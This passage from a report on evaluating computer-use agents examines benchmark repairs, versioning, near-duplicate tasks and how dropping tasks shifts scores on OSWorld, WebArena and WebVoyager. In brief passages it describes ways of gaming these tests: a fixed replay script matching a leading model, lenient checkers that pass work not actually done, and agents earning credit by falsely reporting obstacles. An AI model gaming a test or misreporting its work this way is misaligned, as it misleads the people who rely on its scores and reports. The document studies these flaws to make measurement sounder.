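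XLANG Lab argues for repairing the tasks because the benchmark was changing anyway. Websites were altering their pages and blocking agents, and research groups were making their own edits. The TripAdvisor task wouldn't stay constant even if the maintainers left it alone. This argument is strong for the tasks that use live data but much weaker for the other 90%, which mostly depend on files and programs inside the virtual machine. The maintainers could keep an old version of those tasks, and it should keep working for years.

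The two positions overlap, since Epoch AI praised the effort to correct errors. Numbered releases would address most of its objection, especially if the maintainers ran a few older agents on each one. XLANG Lab already re-ran older agents in July 2025. On the OSWorld page, Xie and colleagues also tell researchers to compare results from the latest version only with the new results. But the official leaderboard still ranks scores from July 2025 alongside scores from August 2026, though some instructions changed in between.

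### One name for several test sets

XLANG Lab calls OSWorld-Verified an "in-place upgrade" of OSWorld. The repaired tasks are at the same web address as the old ones, and none are missing. Cua's *OSWorld-Verified*, a documentation page for a toolkit that runs computer-use agents, describes it as a "curated subset" of OSWorld that works with the evaluation platform HUD, which suggests a smaller benchmark. Cua may have meant only the tasks that its own setup can run, but it also calls them OSWorld-Verified.

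*Work2Skill* (2026), a paper on turning recordings of people's computer work into skills for agents, also uses a subset of 286 tasks from OSWorld-Verified. It lists the identifier of each one, so another group could calculate its own agent's score on the same 286 tasks.

The OSWorld results in *SoftwareGym* (2026), a paper on training agents in artificial software environments, cover 244 tasks in eight single-application categories. In the full benchmark, about a third of the tasks involve several applications. ByteDance's model Seed 2.1 Pro averaged 70.4% over three runs on the 244 tasks, but *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a family of computer-use models, lists the same model at 78.8% on OSWorld-Verified. The two tests differed in more than their tasks, so the gap is weak evidence about which set is harder. If both scores were labeled only "OSWorld", readers could think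 they contradict each other.

The word "Verified" doesn't reliably identify the version either. Epoch AI noticed that many people still call the repaired benchmark "OSWorld". A score reported for "OSWorld" could therefore come from the original tasks, the July 2025 repairs, a later edit or a subset of any of these.

### WebArena Verified

WebArena doesn't depend on live websites, and its main problem was faulty checkers. In one case from Dong and colleagues' audit, an agent correctly listed the five posts, among the top ten in a books forum, that recommended a single book, but WebArena marked the answer wrong.

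In *WebArena Verified* (2025), El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues audited all 812 tasks. They clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected checkers that didn't match their tasks, and added checks of the website's stored data for tasks that require the agent to change something. They also replaced checkers that only searched the agent's answer for certain text.

*Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the documentation from ServiceNow, the software company that hosts the new version, describes a typical task. The agent has to find the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. It returns a structured list in which the months appear as "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The checker converts them all to full names before comparing the months and numbers with the correct ones, so it now accepts any of these spellings, as a person would.

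The new checkers also require the agent to state whether its job was to retrieve information, change something or navigate to a page. On a retrieval task, the original checker could pass an agent that only opened the right page, but the new one fails it. For tasks that are impossible by design, the agent must now give a specific reason, such as "not found" or "permission denied", whereas the original checker accepted a general "N/A".

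Some of these repairs raise scores and others lower them, but the published measurement covers only one of these effects. For the one baseline agent that El hattami and colleagues tested, WebArena Verified reduced false negatives, meaning correct work that the checker fails, by about 11%. This is good evidence that the checkers improved, but it doesn't show whether the agent's overall score went up. A high score on one version also can't substitute for a score on the other. The strongest NorthCUA model reached 73.9% on WebArena Verified, close to the 78% that students achieved on a sample of the original tasks, but the students had different instructions and different checkers graded their work.

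A few repairs changed the skill being tested. The original benchmark used a language model to judge some open-ended answers. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains that the team rewrote some of the questions so that answers could be checked exactly. One instruction that had asked for the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences from its reviews, now asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer.

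The new question is much easier to mark, but an agent could answer it by sorting reviews by rating, without understanding any of the complaints. The question also leaves out criticism in three-star reviews. The change could still be worthwhile for the benchmark as a whole, because an unreliable judge adds its own errors, but it is closer to replacing the task than repairing it.

ServiceNow handles versions more carefully than XLANG Lab did. Every result file records the benchmark version, the task's revision number, and checksums, which are short codes that change whenever someone edits the tasks or the checkers. The software package, *WebArena-Verified* (2026), also includes the original tasks for reference. Logs of agents' network traffic let researchers rescore an old run with a new checker. Subset names can still be ambiguous, because WebArena Verified Hard had 137 tasks in the original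 paper and has 258 in the current package.

### Why a few faulty tasks matter more near the ceiling

When Xie and colleagues released OSWorld, the best agent completed about 12% of the tasks, and a few grading errors hardly mattered. In the official results of 7 August 2026, the highest score was 90.2%, from Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can write code as well as click. Claude Fable 5 had 86.0%, Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 had 83.6%, and Claude Opus 5 had 83.4%. All four had a limit of 100 steps, and each score came from a single run.

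*NorthCUA Technical Report*, from November 2026, lists scores that are closer together. Its own largest model scored 88.6%, and four others scored between 86.0% and 87.6%. With 361 tasks, each task is worth 0.28 points, so about nine tasks separate the highest of these five scores from the lowest. The report warns that some of the scores it collected from other groups include partial credit, which could account for part of this small gap.

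Suppose the checkers for 20 of the 361 tasks require a detail the instruction never mentions, as the car rental task's checker does with noon, so agents can pass only by guessing. If one agent guesses right on 12 of them and another on 8, the first gains a 1.1-point advantage by luck. In July 2025, GTA1 with o3 led Claude 4 Sonnet by nine points, so this would not have changed their order. In November 2026, the same advantage would be enough to swap first and second place in the NorthCUA comparison, because the gaps between agents have shrunk.

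Faulty tasks also make up a larger share of what is left to solve. A score of 90.2% is about 35 tasks short of full marks, and Epoch AI's estimate that 10% of tasks have serious errors comes to 36 tasks. These aren't necessarily the same tasks, since a lenient checker helps agents pass and the maintainers may have fixed some errors since the review. But faults in the benchmark could account for a good part of the gap to 100%, and an agent would have to match some wrong answers to close it completely.

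Agents are also hard to rank on other benchmarks. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) found that neighbouring agents on two leaderboards were statistically tied, and linked this to checker errors. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, cites a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, which the study defined as the top systems' scores bunching together. This can happen at scores well below 100%.

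A leading agent now fails only 35 to 60 tasks, so a group could have someone check the recording of each failure. The group should also check a sample of passes. If it corrects only its own agent's failures, that agent's score can only go up, and the comparison with other agents becomes less fair.

### OSWorld 2.0 as a separate benchmark

XLANG Lab took a different approach with *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, by writing 108 new tasks and giving them a new name, website and leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 20.6% of the new tasks. Readers are unlikely to mistake this for a sudden decline, because the new name shows that the test has changed. Epoch AI describes OSWorld 2.0 as "a separate, harder benchmark" and keeps its results apart from the original's. The OSWorld page is less helpful because it directs visitors to OSWorld 2.0 as "the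 latest version".

The lab also tried to catch the kinds of error it had been repairing in the first benchmark. These included checkers that were too strict, such as those that penalise harmless formatting differences, and checkers that agents could pass without completing the task correctly. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route and the checker tests only the stops along the way, an agent could pass with a driving route. When the lab couldn't make a checker accept every reasonable answer, it tightened the instruction or dropped the task before release.

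The best result in the NorthCUA comparison is 41.7%, from Claude Fable 5.1, so scores still have plenty of room to rise. But because the benchmark has only 108 tasks, each one is worth 0.93 points, more than three times as much as on OSWorld-Verified. A single faulty task therefore distorts the score more.

When a repaired benchmark starts a new series of scores, researchers can't use those scores to extend an old trend line. Running the same agents on both benchmarks helps relate the two sets of scores, but it doesn't provide a way to convert one score into the other.

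A benchmark released under a new name can also change later, so researchers still need to identify the exact release. For example, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper about software that helps agents with long tasks, gives the release as "osworld-v2-2026.06.24", a label that covers the task definitions, the files, the virtual machine and the copies of websites. It also states that its agent could run shell commands, unlike most of the official baselines, and that the model behind the agent also judged the parts of the score that need a judge.

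Scores also depend on whether agents get partial credit for unfinished tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.3% of the tasks in full but earned 62.7% with partial credit, and both are legitimate scores. Some published results also do not specify the set of tasks, so *NorthCUA Technical Report* put ten models in a separate part of its OSWorld 2.0 table.

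## Merging near-duplicate tasks

A benchmark whose tasks all run and whose checkers all work can still give a misleading score if many of the tasks are nearly the same. Merging them gives the repeated operation less weight, but researchers first have to decide which tasks count as the same. This is hard because two tasks can have the same wording but different steps, or the same steps but different wording.

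### Ways of finding near-duplicates

The simplest method is to look for identical text. *RiskWebWorld* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of online checks on merchants and products, removed tasks as duplicates only if both their instructions and their step-by-step procedures were identical. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it misses pairs that differ only in a product name. It also misses 443 of the benchmark's 1,513 tasks, which are copies of other tasks in the set with the procedure removed to make them harder. An average over all 1,513 tasks therefore counts those 443 goals twice.

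Tasks with identical instructions can also test different things. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave phone agents the same instructions in different apps. "Set an alarm for 6:00 PM", for example, means the same thing and has the same success condition in every clock app. Eleven agents averaged 38.7% on the apps that AndroidWorld uses and 27.3% on new apps of the same kinds. Part of this gap could come from the mix of apps, because some categories have more new apps than others. But in the five categories tested for significance, agents did better on the original app for 39 of 50 task templates. So the Android in the Wild tasks about the speaker at Best Buy and the laptop at Target may be less alike than they look, because the shop's website could matter a lot, even though the product probably matters little.

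A second method is to group tasks by template, which is easy for WebArena because its tasks were written from templates. This catches tasks that differ only in a product name, which text matching misses. It doesn't catch duplicates that come from separate templates written by different people for the same steps, and it can group tasks of very different difficulty. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "Fork metaseq" and "Fork all repos from Facebook", which come from one template. Forking means making your own copy of a code project. The first task needs one copy, while the second requires the agent to find all of Facebook's projects and copy each one.

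Researchers can also compare the meaning of instructions using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Similarity is often measured by the cosine, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, pooled 4,497 tasks from four older benchmarks. Removing duplicates with the same project name and issue number left 3,981. The researchers then looked for pairs of issue descriptions with a similarity above a threshold (for example, 0.9) and inspected borderline cases by hand, which left 3,100 tasks.

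Embeddings can find paraphrases that exact matching misses, but they compare task descriptions rather than the work involved. "Turn Bluetooth on" and "turn Bluetooth off" involve nearly the same taps, while the two forking tasks don't, yet an embedding could easily place the tasks in each pair close together. Embeddings also don't capture the starting state or the checker unless researchers include them in the text.

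The last method compares agents' results rather than the text of the tasks. If agents that pass one task nearly always pass another, the second task adds little information about those agents. In *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks*, Vasilescu, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) used such patterns in Microsoft's records of its Excel agent to choose small sets of tasks that predict the full score. This method can reveal redundancy that nobody would notice from the instructions, but it has some awkward limitations.

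Tasks that every agent passes cannot be told apart by their results, and neither can tasks that every agent fails. In one part of the Microsoft data, with 99 test runs on 715 tasks, 120 tasks gave the same result in every run. A chart task and a macro task that failed in every run would look like duplicates, even though a better agent might pass only one of them. The problem is worse with few agents. Five agents can produce only 32 different patterns of passes and failures, so many of OSWorld's 369 tasks would match by chance.

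The patterns also change as agents improve. With the best method that Vasilescu and colleagues tried, ten tasks explained 73% of the variation in full scores when the test included agent versions from the same period. This fell to 49% when they used earlier versions to predict the scores of later ones. Two tasks that looked redundant with older agents may therefore distinguish between newer ones.

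None of these methods seems safe enough to merge tasks automatically. A sensible approach is to use them to find candidate pairs, then have a person compare the apps, starting states, steps and checkers. The person should not know which of the tasks the group's own agent passed, because merging, like removal, can raise that agent's score.

### The choice of threshold

Any method based on similarity needs a cutoff, and small changes to it can matter a great deal. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, measured this for descriptions of software tools, such as a function that looks up the weather. The counting problem is the same for GUI tasks. Afsar compared two tool-use benchmarks, BFCL v4 and UltraTool, with tools that people had published for real use.

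Afsar first removed exact repeats, which made up 68.8% of the raw BFCL records. He then calculated the share of remaining tools whose similarity to at least one other tool was above a given threshold.

| Similarity threshold | BFCL v4 | UltraTool | Published tools |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70 | 16.7% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 9.7% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.85 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.90 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

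Of the 2,724 tools left in BFCL after the first step, about 455 count as near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.70, but only about 74 do at 0.90. Both counts are correct for their thresholds, so if a paper reports only "we removed near-duplicates", readers can't tell which threshold the researchers used.

Even with the threshold, merging would remove a smaller share of tools than these percentages, because one tool from each group remains. It would remove about 228 of the 455 tools if they all came in pairs, and nearly all of them if they formed a few large groups. Tools can also form chains, in which A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C have little in common. Researchers need a rule for such cases before they start merging.

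Afsar's measure counts shared words and pairs of words, giving more weight to rare ones. It doesn't use embeddings, so it misses tools that do the same thing but are described in different words, and a threshold of 0.90 on his scale doesn't correspond to 0.9 in *CONTEXTBENCH*. The figures for a GUI benchmark could also be quite different, because many GUI instructions are one short sentence, in which changing a product name changes a large part of the text.

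He also reports that an earlier version of the analysis removed exact repeats within each file but missed those between files, which inflated one result by fourteen points. Anyone whose benchmark stores each app's tasks in a separate file should therefore search for repeats across all the files.

The best way to choose a similarity threshold is probably to read a few dozen pairs of tasks on either side of a proposed value. If most pairs just below it also involve the same steps, the threshold is too high. Reporting the number of merged tasks at two or three thresholds would then show readers how much that number depends on the threshold.

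### How merging changes the weights

Suppose six of a benchmark's ten tasks are variants of one operation, such as making a chart from a spreadsheet. Agent A can make charts but does little else, while Agent B passes every task except the chart ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chart variants passed, out of 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Other tasks passed, out of 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Score on all ten tasks | 70% | 40% |
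| Score with the six variants merged into one | 40% | 80% |

The merge reverses the ranking, although neither agent changed and none of the tasks was faulty. Charts fell from 60% of the score to 20%. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) describes the same effect across whole benchmarks, where averaging scores from several that overlap gives disproportionate weight to the abilities they measure repeatedly.

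Whether merging corrects the score depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing an agent to make charts all day should prefer A, while someone who cares how many different operations an agent can handle should prefer B. The original weights are often an accident, since filling in a template six times takes much less work than writing six new tasks. But weighting every operation equally is also a choice, and it may be no closer to how people use computers.

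### Effective sample size

Near-duplicates also make a score look more precise than it is. Ten tasks that always pass or fail together provide no more evidence than one. A standard approximation, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to AI safety tests built from templates, estimates how many independent tasks would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

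Here *n* is the number of tasks, *m* is the average number of tasks in a group, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. If *ρ* is 0, an agent's result on one variant doesn't help predict its results on the others, and every task counts in full. If *ρ* is 1, an agent always passes or fails all the variants in a group together, and each group counts as one task.

WebArena has 812 tasks in 241 groups, so *m* is about 3.37. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the calculation is

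$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{812}{1+(2.37\times0.5)} \approx 372$$

For an agent that scores 50%, the 95% margin of error would be about ±5.1 points, compared with ±3.4 points if all 812 tasks were independent. The effective number of tasks depends heavily on the assumed correlation, falling from about 656 at a correlation of 0.1 to about 259 at 0.9.

The early results from Zhou and colleagues allow a rough check on the correlation of 0.5. GPT-4 passed 117 tasks (14.41%). If those passes had been spread at random across 241 templates of equal size, they would have reached about 98 templates, but they reached only 61. A correlation of around 0.5 would produce roughly that much clustering. However, GPT-4 passed every variant of only four templates, fewer than that correlation would predict, so the fit isn't great. GPT-4 is also a very weak agent by current standards, and the correlation could be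 higher or lower for an agent that passes most of WebArena.

The formula is a first approximation that works best when the groups are of similar size. It overstates the effective number of tasks when a few templates have many variants. When researchers compare two agents on the same tasks, the relevant correlation is between the differences in the agents' results. This correlation may be smaller than the one for a single agent's results because the same templates are hard for both agents.

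Tran and colleagues dealt with this problem more directly, using real GUI runs. They tested whether a short list of sub-goals in the prompt helped agents, and compared 2,285 pairs of runs with and without the list. The list raised success by 3.2 points. If all the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about ±1.8 points. They instead grouped the pairs by agent and app, repeatedly drew whole groups at random, and recalculated the difference each time. This gave a range of 0.3 to 6.1 points, or about ±2.9, which nearly includes zero. The 2,285 pairs therefore gave only about as much precision as 900 independent ones.

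Merging the variants reduces precision further, because the extra variants add some information, though less than new tasks would. One task from each of WebArena's 241 templates would give a margin of error of about ±6.3 points, wider than the ±5.1 points from keeping all the variants at a correlation of 0.5.

### Averaging by template

Researchers can change the weights without deleting anything. They first calculate the success rate within each template, then take the average of those rates:

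$$\text{template average} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\text{passes in template }t}{\text{tasks in template }t}$$

where *T* is the number of templates. In the ten-task example, the six chart variants form one template and the other tasks form four more. Agent A gets full marks on two of the five templates and scores 40%, while agent B scores 80%, exactly as they did after the merge.

The two methods give different results when an agent passes only some of the variants. If agent A could make only three of the six charts, it would get half a point for that template and score 30% overall. Keeping a single chart task would give it either 20% or 40%, depending on which one the researchers kept.

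*WebArena Verified* keeps all 812 tasks and reports template averages with 95% confidence intervals. Its software includes a template number in the result file for each task, such as 270 for the task about monthly order counts. If a group publishes these files, readers can calculate both the ordinary success rate and the template average from the same runs.

If every template had the same number of tasks, the two scores would be identical. A large gap between them therefore means that the agent does much better or worse on templates with many variants than on templates with few.

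Averaging gives a template with one task as much weight as a template with six, so one unlucky run or faulty checker can matter more than before. It also doesn't correct mistakes in the grouping. If a benchmark has ten slightly different templates for searching a shop, searching still counts ten times. Researchers can address this by averaging again at a higher level, as Tran and colleagues did when they averaged the tasks and runs within each app and then gave every app equal weight. But each new level requires another decision about what should count equally.

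### The OSWorld tasks in OS-MAP

*OS-MAP* shows that merging can be hard to separate from other edits. It keeps 255 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, drops the other 114, and adds 161 new ones, for a total of 416. (One passage in the paper gives 296 kept and 138 added, but those don't add up to 416.)

Some of the dropped tasks were templated spreadsheet operations, such as calculating summary statistics or drawing a chart, that OSWorld had taken from an older dataset called SheetCopilot. Keeping only one or two tasks from each group of near-duplicates is a reasonable way to stop one kind of spreadsheet work from dominating the benchmark.

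The authors also removed tasks that they considered too narrow, such as setting a particular combination of font size, line spacing and paragraph alignment. They objected that these tasks test knowledge of one program's menus rather than general ability. That may be true, but a task can be narrow without duplicating another, and plenty of office work consists of this kind of formatting, so removing such tasks is a judgement about what the benchmark should measure.

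*OS-MAP* also removed infeasible tasks. If it removed all 30 of them, the other two reasons account for about 84 tasks. The paper does not give separate counts for each reason, so readers cannot work out how much of any change in an agent's score comes from merging. The spreadsheet merge reduces the weight of one skill and the infeasible tasks test another, so merging and removal could move the same agent's score in opposite directions.

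Like OSWorld 2.0, *OS-MAP* at least has its own name, so readers are unlikely to mistake its scores for OSWorld scores.

### Reasons to keep the variants

People repeat tasks on computers. If an accountant makes the same kind of summary table every day for different clients, a benchmark with many such tasks may reflect the job better than one where every task is different. Merging those tasks into one would give a daily operation the same weight as a rare one.

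This argument needs evidence about what people do, though, and the number of variants in a benchmark usually isn't evidence of that. Zhou and colleagues asked WebArena's task writers to write several versions of each template, and nothing suggests that the number of versions was based on how often users make each request. Usage data would be a better basis for the weights. *OS-MAP* tried something like this by using industry statistics and a public survey to decide which activities to cover. Its main source was a report on mobile phones, adapted for desktops, so the result is only a rough guide, but it is a more defensible starting point than counting templates.

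The stronger argument for keeping variants is that they test reliability. In 2023, GPT-4 often completed only one variant of a WebArena template. An agent that can add one product to a basket but fails with the next is much less useful than one that can add both, and a benchmark with one task per template can't measure that difference.

Variants also make memorisation harder. Fixed starting states allowed D'Oro and colleagues' replay script to match a leading model on OSWorld. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulated phone environment, has 416 templates and changes the wording, details and app contents each time one is used, which produces more than 27,000 different tasks. A script with fixed clicks would fail most tasks where the right answer depends on those changes. The variants that make *MobileGym* hard to cheat would look highly redundant to someone who compared only the text of the tasks.

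Variants that change nothing an agent has to deal with are less worth keeping. When Tran and colleagues chose apps for their benchmark, they compared features such as menu depth and the number of main screens, and left out apps with nearly identical interfaces. Those apps would have added computing time without testing the agents on anything new.

### Scoring a group of variants

Once researchers have identified a group of near-duplicates, they can keep one representative, average the scores on all the variants, or count the group as passed only if the agent passes every variant. These methods give very different scores, as the table shows for a group of six.

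| Agent's behaviour | One representative | Average | All six required |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passes each variant 90% of the time, independently | 90% chance of a pass | 90% expected | 53% chance of a pass |
| Passes each variant 80% of the time, independently | 80% chance of a pass | 80% expected | 26% chance of a pass |
| Always passes five and always fails the sixth | 83% chance of a pass | 83% | Always fails |

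Keeping one representative from each group requires the fewest runs. In the long run it gives the same score as averaging, but the result depends much more on luck because each group contributes either 0 or 1. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents on one task from each of AndroidWorld's 116 templates. It used a fixed random seed, the number that determines how the software fills in the blanks, so every agent in the paper received identical tasks and the comparison between them was fair. Researchers using a different seed would get different names, dates and amounts, which could make some tasks harder.

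Researchers who keep one task from each group of near-duplicates should choose it at random before they see any results. Picking the clearest or most reliable variant will tend to raise the score, because clear tasks are often easier.

Averaging seems the best default when a group can run every task. It uses all the results, gives partial credit to an agent that succeeds on only some of the near-duplicates, and keeps the full results available to anyone who wants to weight them differently.

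Requiring an agent to pass every variant is appropriate when one failure in six would be unacceptable, such as when the agent sends payments. But the result depends on the size of the group. An agent that passes each variant 80% of the time has a 64% chance of passing a group of two and a 26% chance of passing a group of six, so researchers should use the same number of variants for every template.

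This rule is also very sensitive to faulty checkers. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors. At that rate, 47% of groups of six would contain at least one faulty task if the errors were independent, and a perfect agent could fail all of those groups. Variants from one template often share a checker, which would concentrate the errors in fewer groups, but researchers should still repair the checkers before scoring this way.

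## Calculating how removal changes a score

Merging near-duplicate tasks reduces their weight in the score, and removing a task reduces its weight to zero. The effect of a removal depends on how many tasks the researchers dropped and how well the agent would have done on them. Papers often give the number of dropped tasks but seldom the agent's results on them, since in many cases the researchers dropped tasks they couldn't run.

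### The removal formula

Suppose researchers remove a share *r* of a benchmark's tasks. Let *k* be an agent's success rate on the tasks they kept and *d* its success rate on the tasks they dropped. The full-set score is the average of the two, weighted by the number of tasks in each part:

$$\text{full score} = (1-r)k + rd$$

The curated score is *k*, so the difference is

$$\text{curated score} - \text{full score} = k - (1-r)k - rd = r(k-d)$$

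Removing tasks changes an agent's score by the share of tasks removed multiplied by the difference between its success rates on kept and removed tasks (kept minus removed). If researchers remove tasks at random, this difference is zero on average, and the score changes only by chance. If they remove tasks that are harder for the agent, the score rises. Selection bias, the distortion that arises when kept and removed tasks differ systematically, affects the score through this difference.

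*Back to Basics* has a rare case in which all the numbers are available. The researchers ran one version of their web agent on all 643 WebVoyager tasks, then recalculated its score on the 536 tasks they had decided to keep. The score rose from 60.3% to 69.2%. The agent had passed 17 of the 107 removed tasks, or 15.9%, so the gap was 53.3 points:

$$\frac{107}{643}\times 53.3 \approx 8.9 \text{ points}$$

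The same agent gained only 0.4 points on Online-Mind2Web, going from 25.7% of 300 tasks to 26.1% of 280. The gain was small because the researchers removed a smaller share of the tasks and because the agent's pass rates on the removed and remaining tasks were much closer. The scores imply that it passed about four of the 20 removed tasks, only six points below its rate on the rest. Removing hard tasks does little to raise an agent's score if it also fails most of the others.

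The 17 passes on the dropped WebVoyager tasks are a little surprising, because the researchers meant to drop tasks that were outdated or that no agent could complete from their network. They dropped 48 tasks that earlier work had treated as impossible, 16 that they had run with outdated wording, and 43 on the Cambridge Dictionary website, which blocked their browser on nearly every visit. Either some of these tasks were possible, or the AI judge passed work that it should have failed.

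The formula can also be used to calculate the score on the tasks left out. Minitap's early phone agent scored 79.4% on its 90 cloud tasks and 83.2% on all 116 AndroidWorld tasks, so it must have averaged about 96% on the other 26.

### When the ranking changes

If every agent fails every removed task, *d* is 0 and the formula reduces to

$$\text{curated score} = \frac{\text{full score}}{1-r}$$

If every agent failed the removed tasks, all scores rise by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. Removing 48 such tasks from WebVoyager's 643 multiplies each score by 643/595, or about 1.08. An agent's score of 50% becomes 54.0%, and another's score of 80% becomes 86.5%. The gap between them grows from 30 points to 32.4, although both agents completed the same tasks as before.

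This is the case that makes removal look harmless, and it does apply to tasks that researchers have shown to be unexecutable by trying a known solution. It doesn't apply to tasks that only some agents fail. Suppose researchers remove 20 tasks from a benchmark of 100:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kept tasks passed, out of 80 | 60 | 56 |
| Removed tasks passed, out of 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Score on the curated set | 75% | 70% |
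| Score on the full set | 60% | 66% |

Agent A trails Agent B by six points on the full set but leads by five on the curated set, because the removal adds 15 points to A's score and only four to B's. A's developers could produce this result without meaning to cheat if they took their own agent's 20 failures as proof that the tasks were broken.

It is easier to tell whether a ranking would hold on the full set by counting tasks than by comparing percentages. Agent A passes four more of the kept tasks than Agent B, so B would overtake A on the full set only by passing at least five more of the removed tasks than A does. That is quite possible with 20 removed tasks. If the researchers had removed only three, A would have stayed ahead regardless of the results on those three.

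### Worst-case bounds

When nobody has published results on the removed tasks, a reader can still work out the lowest and highest possible full-set scores. The lowest counts every removed task as failed and the highest counts every one as passed. For an agent that passed *P* of the kept tasks, when researchers removed *R* tasks from a full set of *N*, the bounds are

$$\frac{P}{N} \le \text{full score} \le \frac{P+R}{N}$$

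According to Epoch AI, most OSWorld evaluations leave out the benchmark's eight Google Drive tasks. An agent that passes 217 of the other 361 tasks scores 60.1%. On all 369 tasks, it would score between 58.8% (217/369) if it failed all eight and 61.0% (225/369) if it passed them all.

The distance between the bounds always equals the share of tasks removed, here 2.2 points. If another group reports 220 passes out of 369 (59.6%), its score falls between the bounds, and readers cannot tell from the two published scores which agent is better. The first agent would need to pass at least four of the Google Drive tasks to score higher.

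Assuming that the removed tasks are no easier for the agent than the kept ones lowers the upper bound to the curated score, so the range in this example becomes 58.8% to 60.1%. This assumption is often fair when the researchers dropped tasks as broken or outdated, but it failed for Minitap's early agent.

Even the wider bounds account only for the missing results. They don't include random variation between runs, and they hold only if the kept tasks are unchanged from the original benchmark.

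### Removing tasks that are impossible by design

Assuming that removed tasks are at least as hard as the others is especially risky when the removed tasks are impossible by design. OSWorld has 30 such tasks, which an agent passes by declaring them infeasible, so an agent that gives up quickly may do better on them than on the other tasks.

Consider a cautious agent that often stops when it has doubts, and an over-eager one that nearly always tries something:

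| | Cautious agent | Over-eager agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Impossible tasks passed, out of 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Other tasks passed, out of 339 | 200 | 214 |
| Score on all 369 tasks | 61.5% | 58.8% |
| Score without the impossible tasks | 59.0% | 63.1% |

Removing the impossible tasks lowers the cautious agent's score by 2.5 points, raises the over-eager agent's by 4.3, and reverses their order. The cautious agent probably gives up on some feasible tasks that it could have completed. After the removal, it still loses points for those but no longer gets credit for correctly stopping on impossible tasks.

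Which score is more useful depends on what happens when someone asks the agent to do something impossible. If the agent would only waste a few minutes, the 339 feasible tasks may be all that matters. If it might change the wrong setting or edit the wrong file, its record on the 30 infeasible tasks matters a lot. *OS-MAP* dropped these tasks because they are difficult to evaluate, but that doesn't make the skill they test less important.

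How readily an agent declares a task impossible also depends on its instructions. According to OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025), which describes how the company tested its computer-use agent, the OSWorld prompt allowed the agent to stop and state that a task was infeasible. The WebArena prompt instructed it to answer "N/A" if a task seemed impossible, but 0 if a count came to zero. Such instructions could easily change how many impossible tasks an agent passes, so removing those tasks may affect the score differently in two tests of the same model.

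Instead of removing a blocked task, some researchers give agents credit for reporting the obstacle, which keeps the task usable for longer. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebTailBench, a benchmark that gives an agent full credit for correctly reporting that, for example, a booking has sold out. The judge must be able to tell whether the booking really has sold out, since an agent could otherwise earn points by falsely reporting obstacles.

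### What developers removed from WebVoyager

WebVoyager has had more varied removals than OSWorld, partly because its tasks depend on live websites and nobody has maintained the list. In March 2026, *Emergence WebVoyager* reported an audit in which two people reviewed each of the 643 tasks. The audit also compared how developers had run the benchmark:

| System | Tasks removed | Reported score | Method of judging |
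|---|---:|---:|---|
| Browser Use | 55 | 89% | AI model, then manual correction of failures |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 8 | 85.8% | AI model |
| Convergence | 3 | 82% | AI model, then a full manual check |
| Google's Project Mariner | Unspecified | 83.5% | Three people per task |
| OpenAI's Operator | Unspecified | 87% | Unknown |

The companies' own reports confirm the first two counts. In *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, Zunic reports a score of 89.1% after removing 55 tasks. Removing 55 from 643 leaves 588 tasks, but he says 586 were tested. Skyvern reports 85.85% after removing eight tasks, which would leave 635. No whole number of passes out of 635 gives exactly 85.85% (545 gives 85.83%), so its count may also be slightly off. These discrepancies are too small to affect the comparison much.

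The audit's entry for Operator is incomplete. In its January 2025 evaluation document, OpenAI said that it removed 35 broken tasks and used GPT-4o as the judge. It also warned that earlier WebVoyager results might not be directly comparable because they came from different times and had different sets of tasks removed. The document does not list the 35 tasks.

With these numbers, a reader can calculate worst-case bounds for every system except Project Mariner, rounding each score to the nearest whole number of passes:

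| System | Passes implied by the score | Curated score | Possible score on all 643 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Browser Use | 524 of 588 | 89.1% | 81.5% to 90.0% |
| Operator | 529 of 608 | 87.0% | 82.3% to 87.7% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 545 of 635 | 85.8% | 84.8% to 86.0% |
| Convergence | 525 of 640 | 82% | 81.6% to 82.1% |

Browser Use leads Skyvern by more than three points in the published scores, but their order on the full set is undetermined because Skyvern's whole range of possible full-set scores lies inside Browser Use's. Browser Use's agent would fall behind Skyvern's if it passed 20 or fewer of its 55 removed tasks, and would stay ahead if it passed 30 or more. If it passed 21 to 29, the order would depend on how many of its eight removed tasks Skyvern's agent passed.

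The agent in *Back to Basics* passed 16% of the tasks its researchers removed. At the same rate, Browser Use's agent would have passed about nine of its 55 removed tasks and scored 82.9%, behind Skyvern. This is a very rough guess, because Browser Use tested a different agent and removed a different list of tasks. Browser Use's lead over Convergence is less doubtful. Their ranges overlap slightly, but Browser Use's agent would need to pass only five of the 55 tasks to be sure of the lead.

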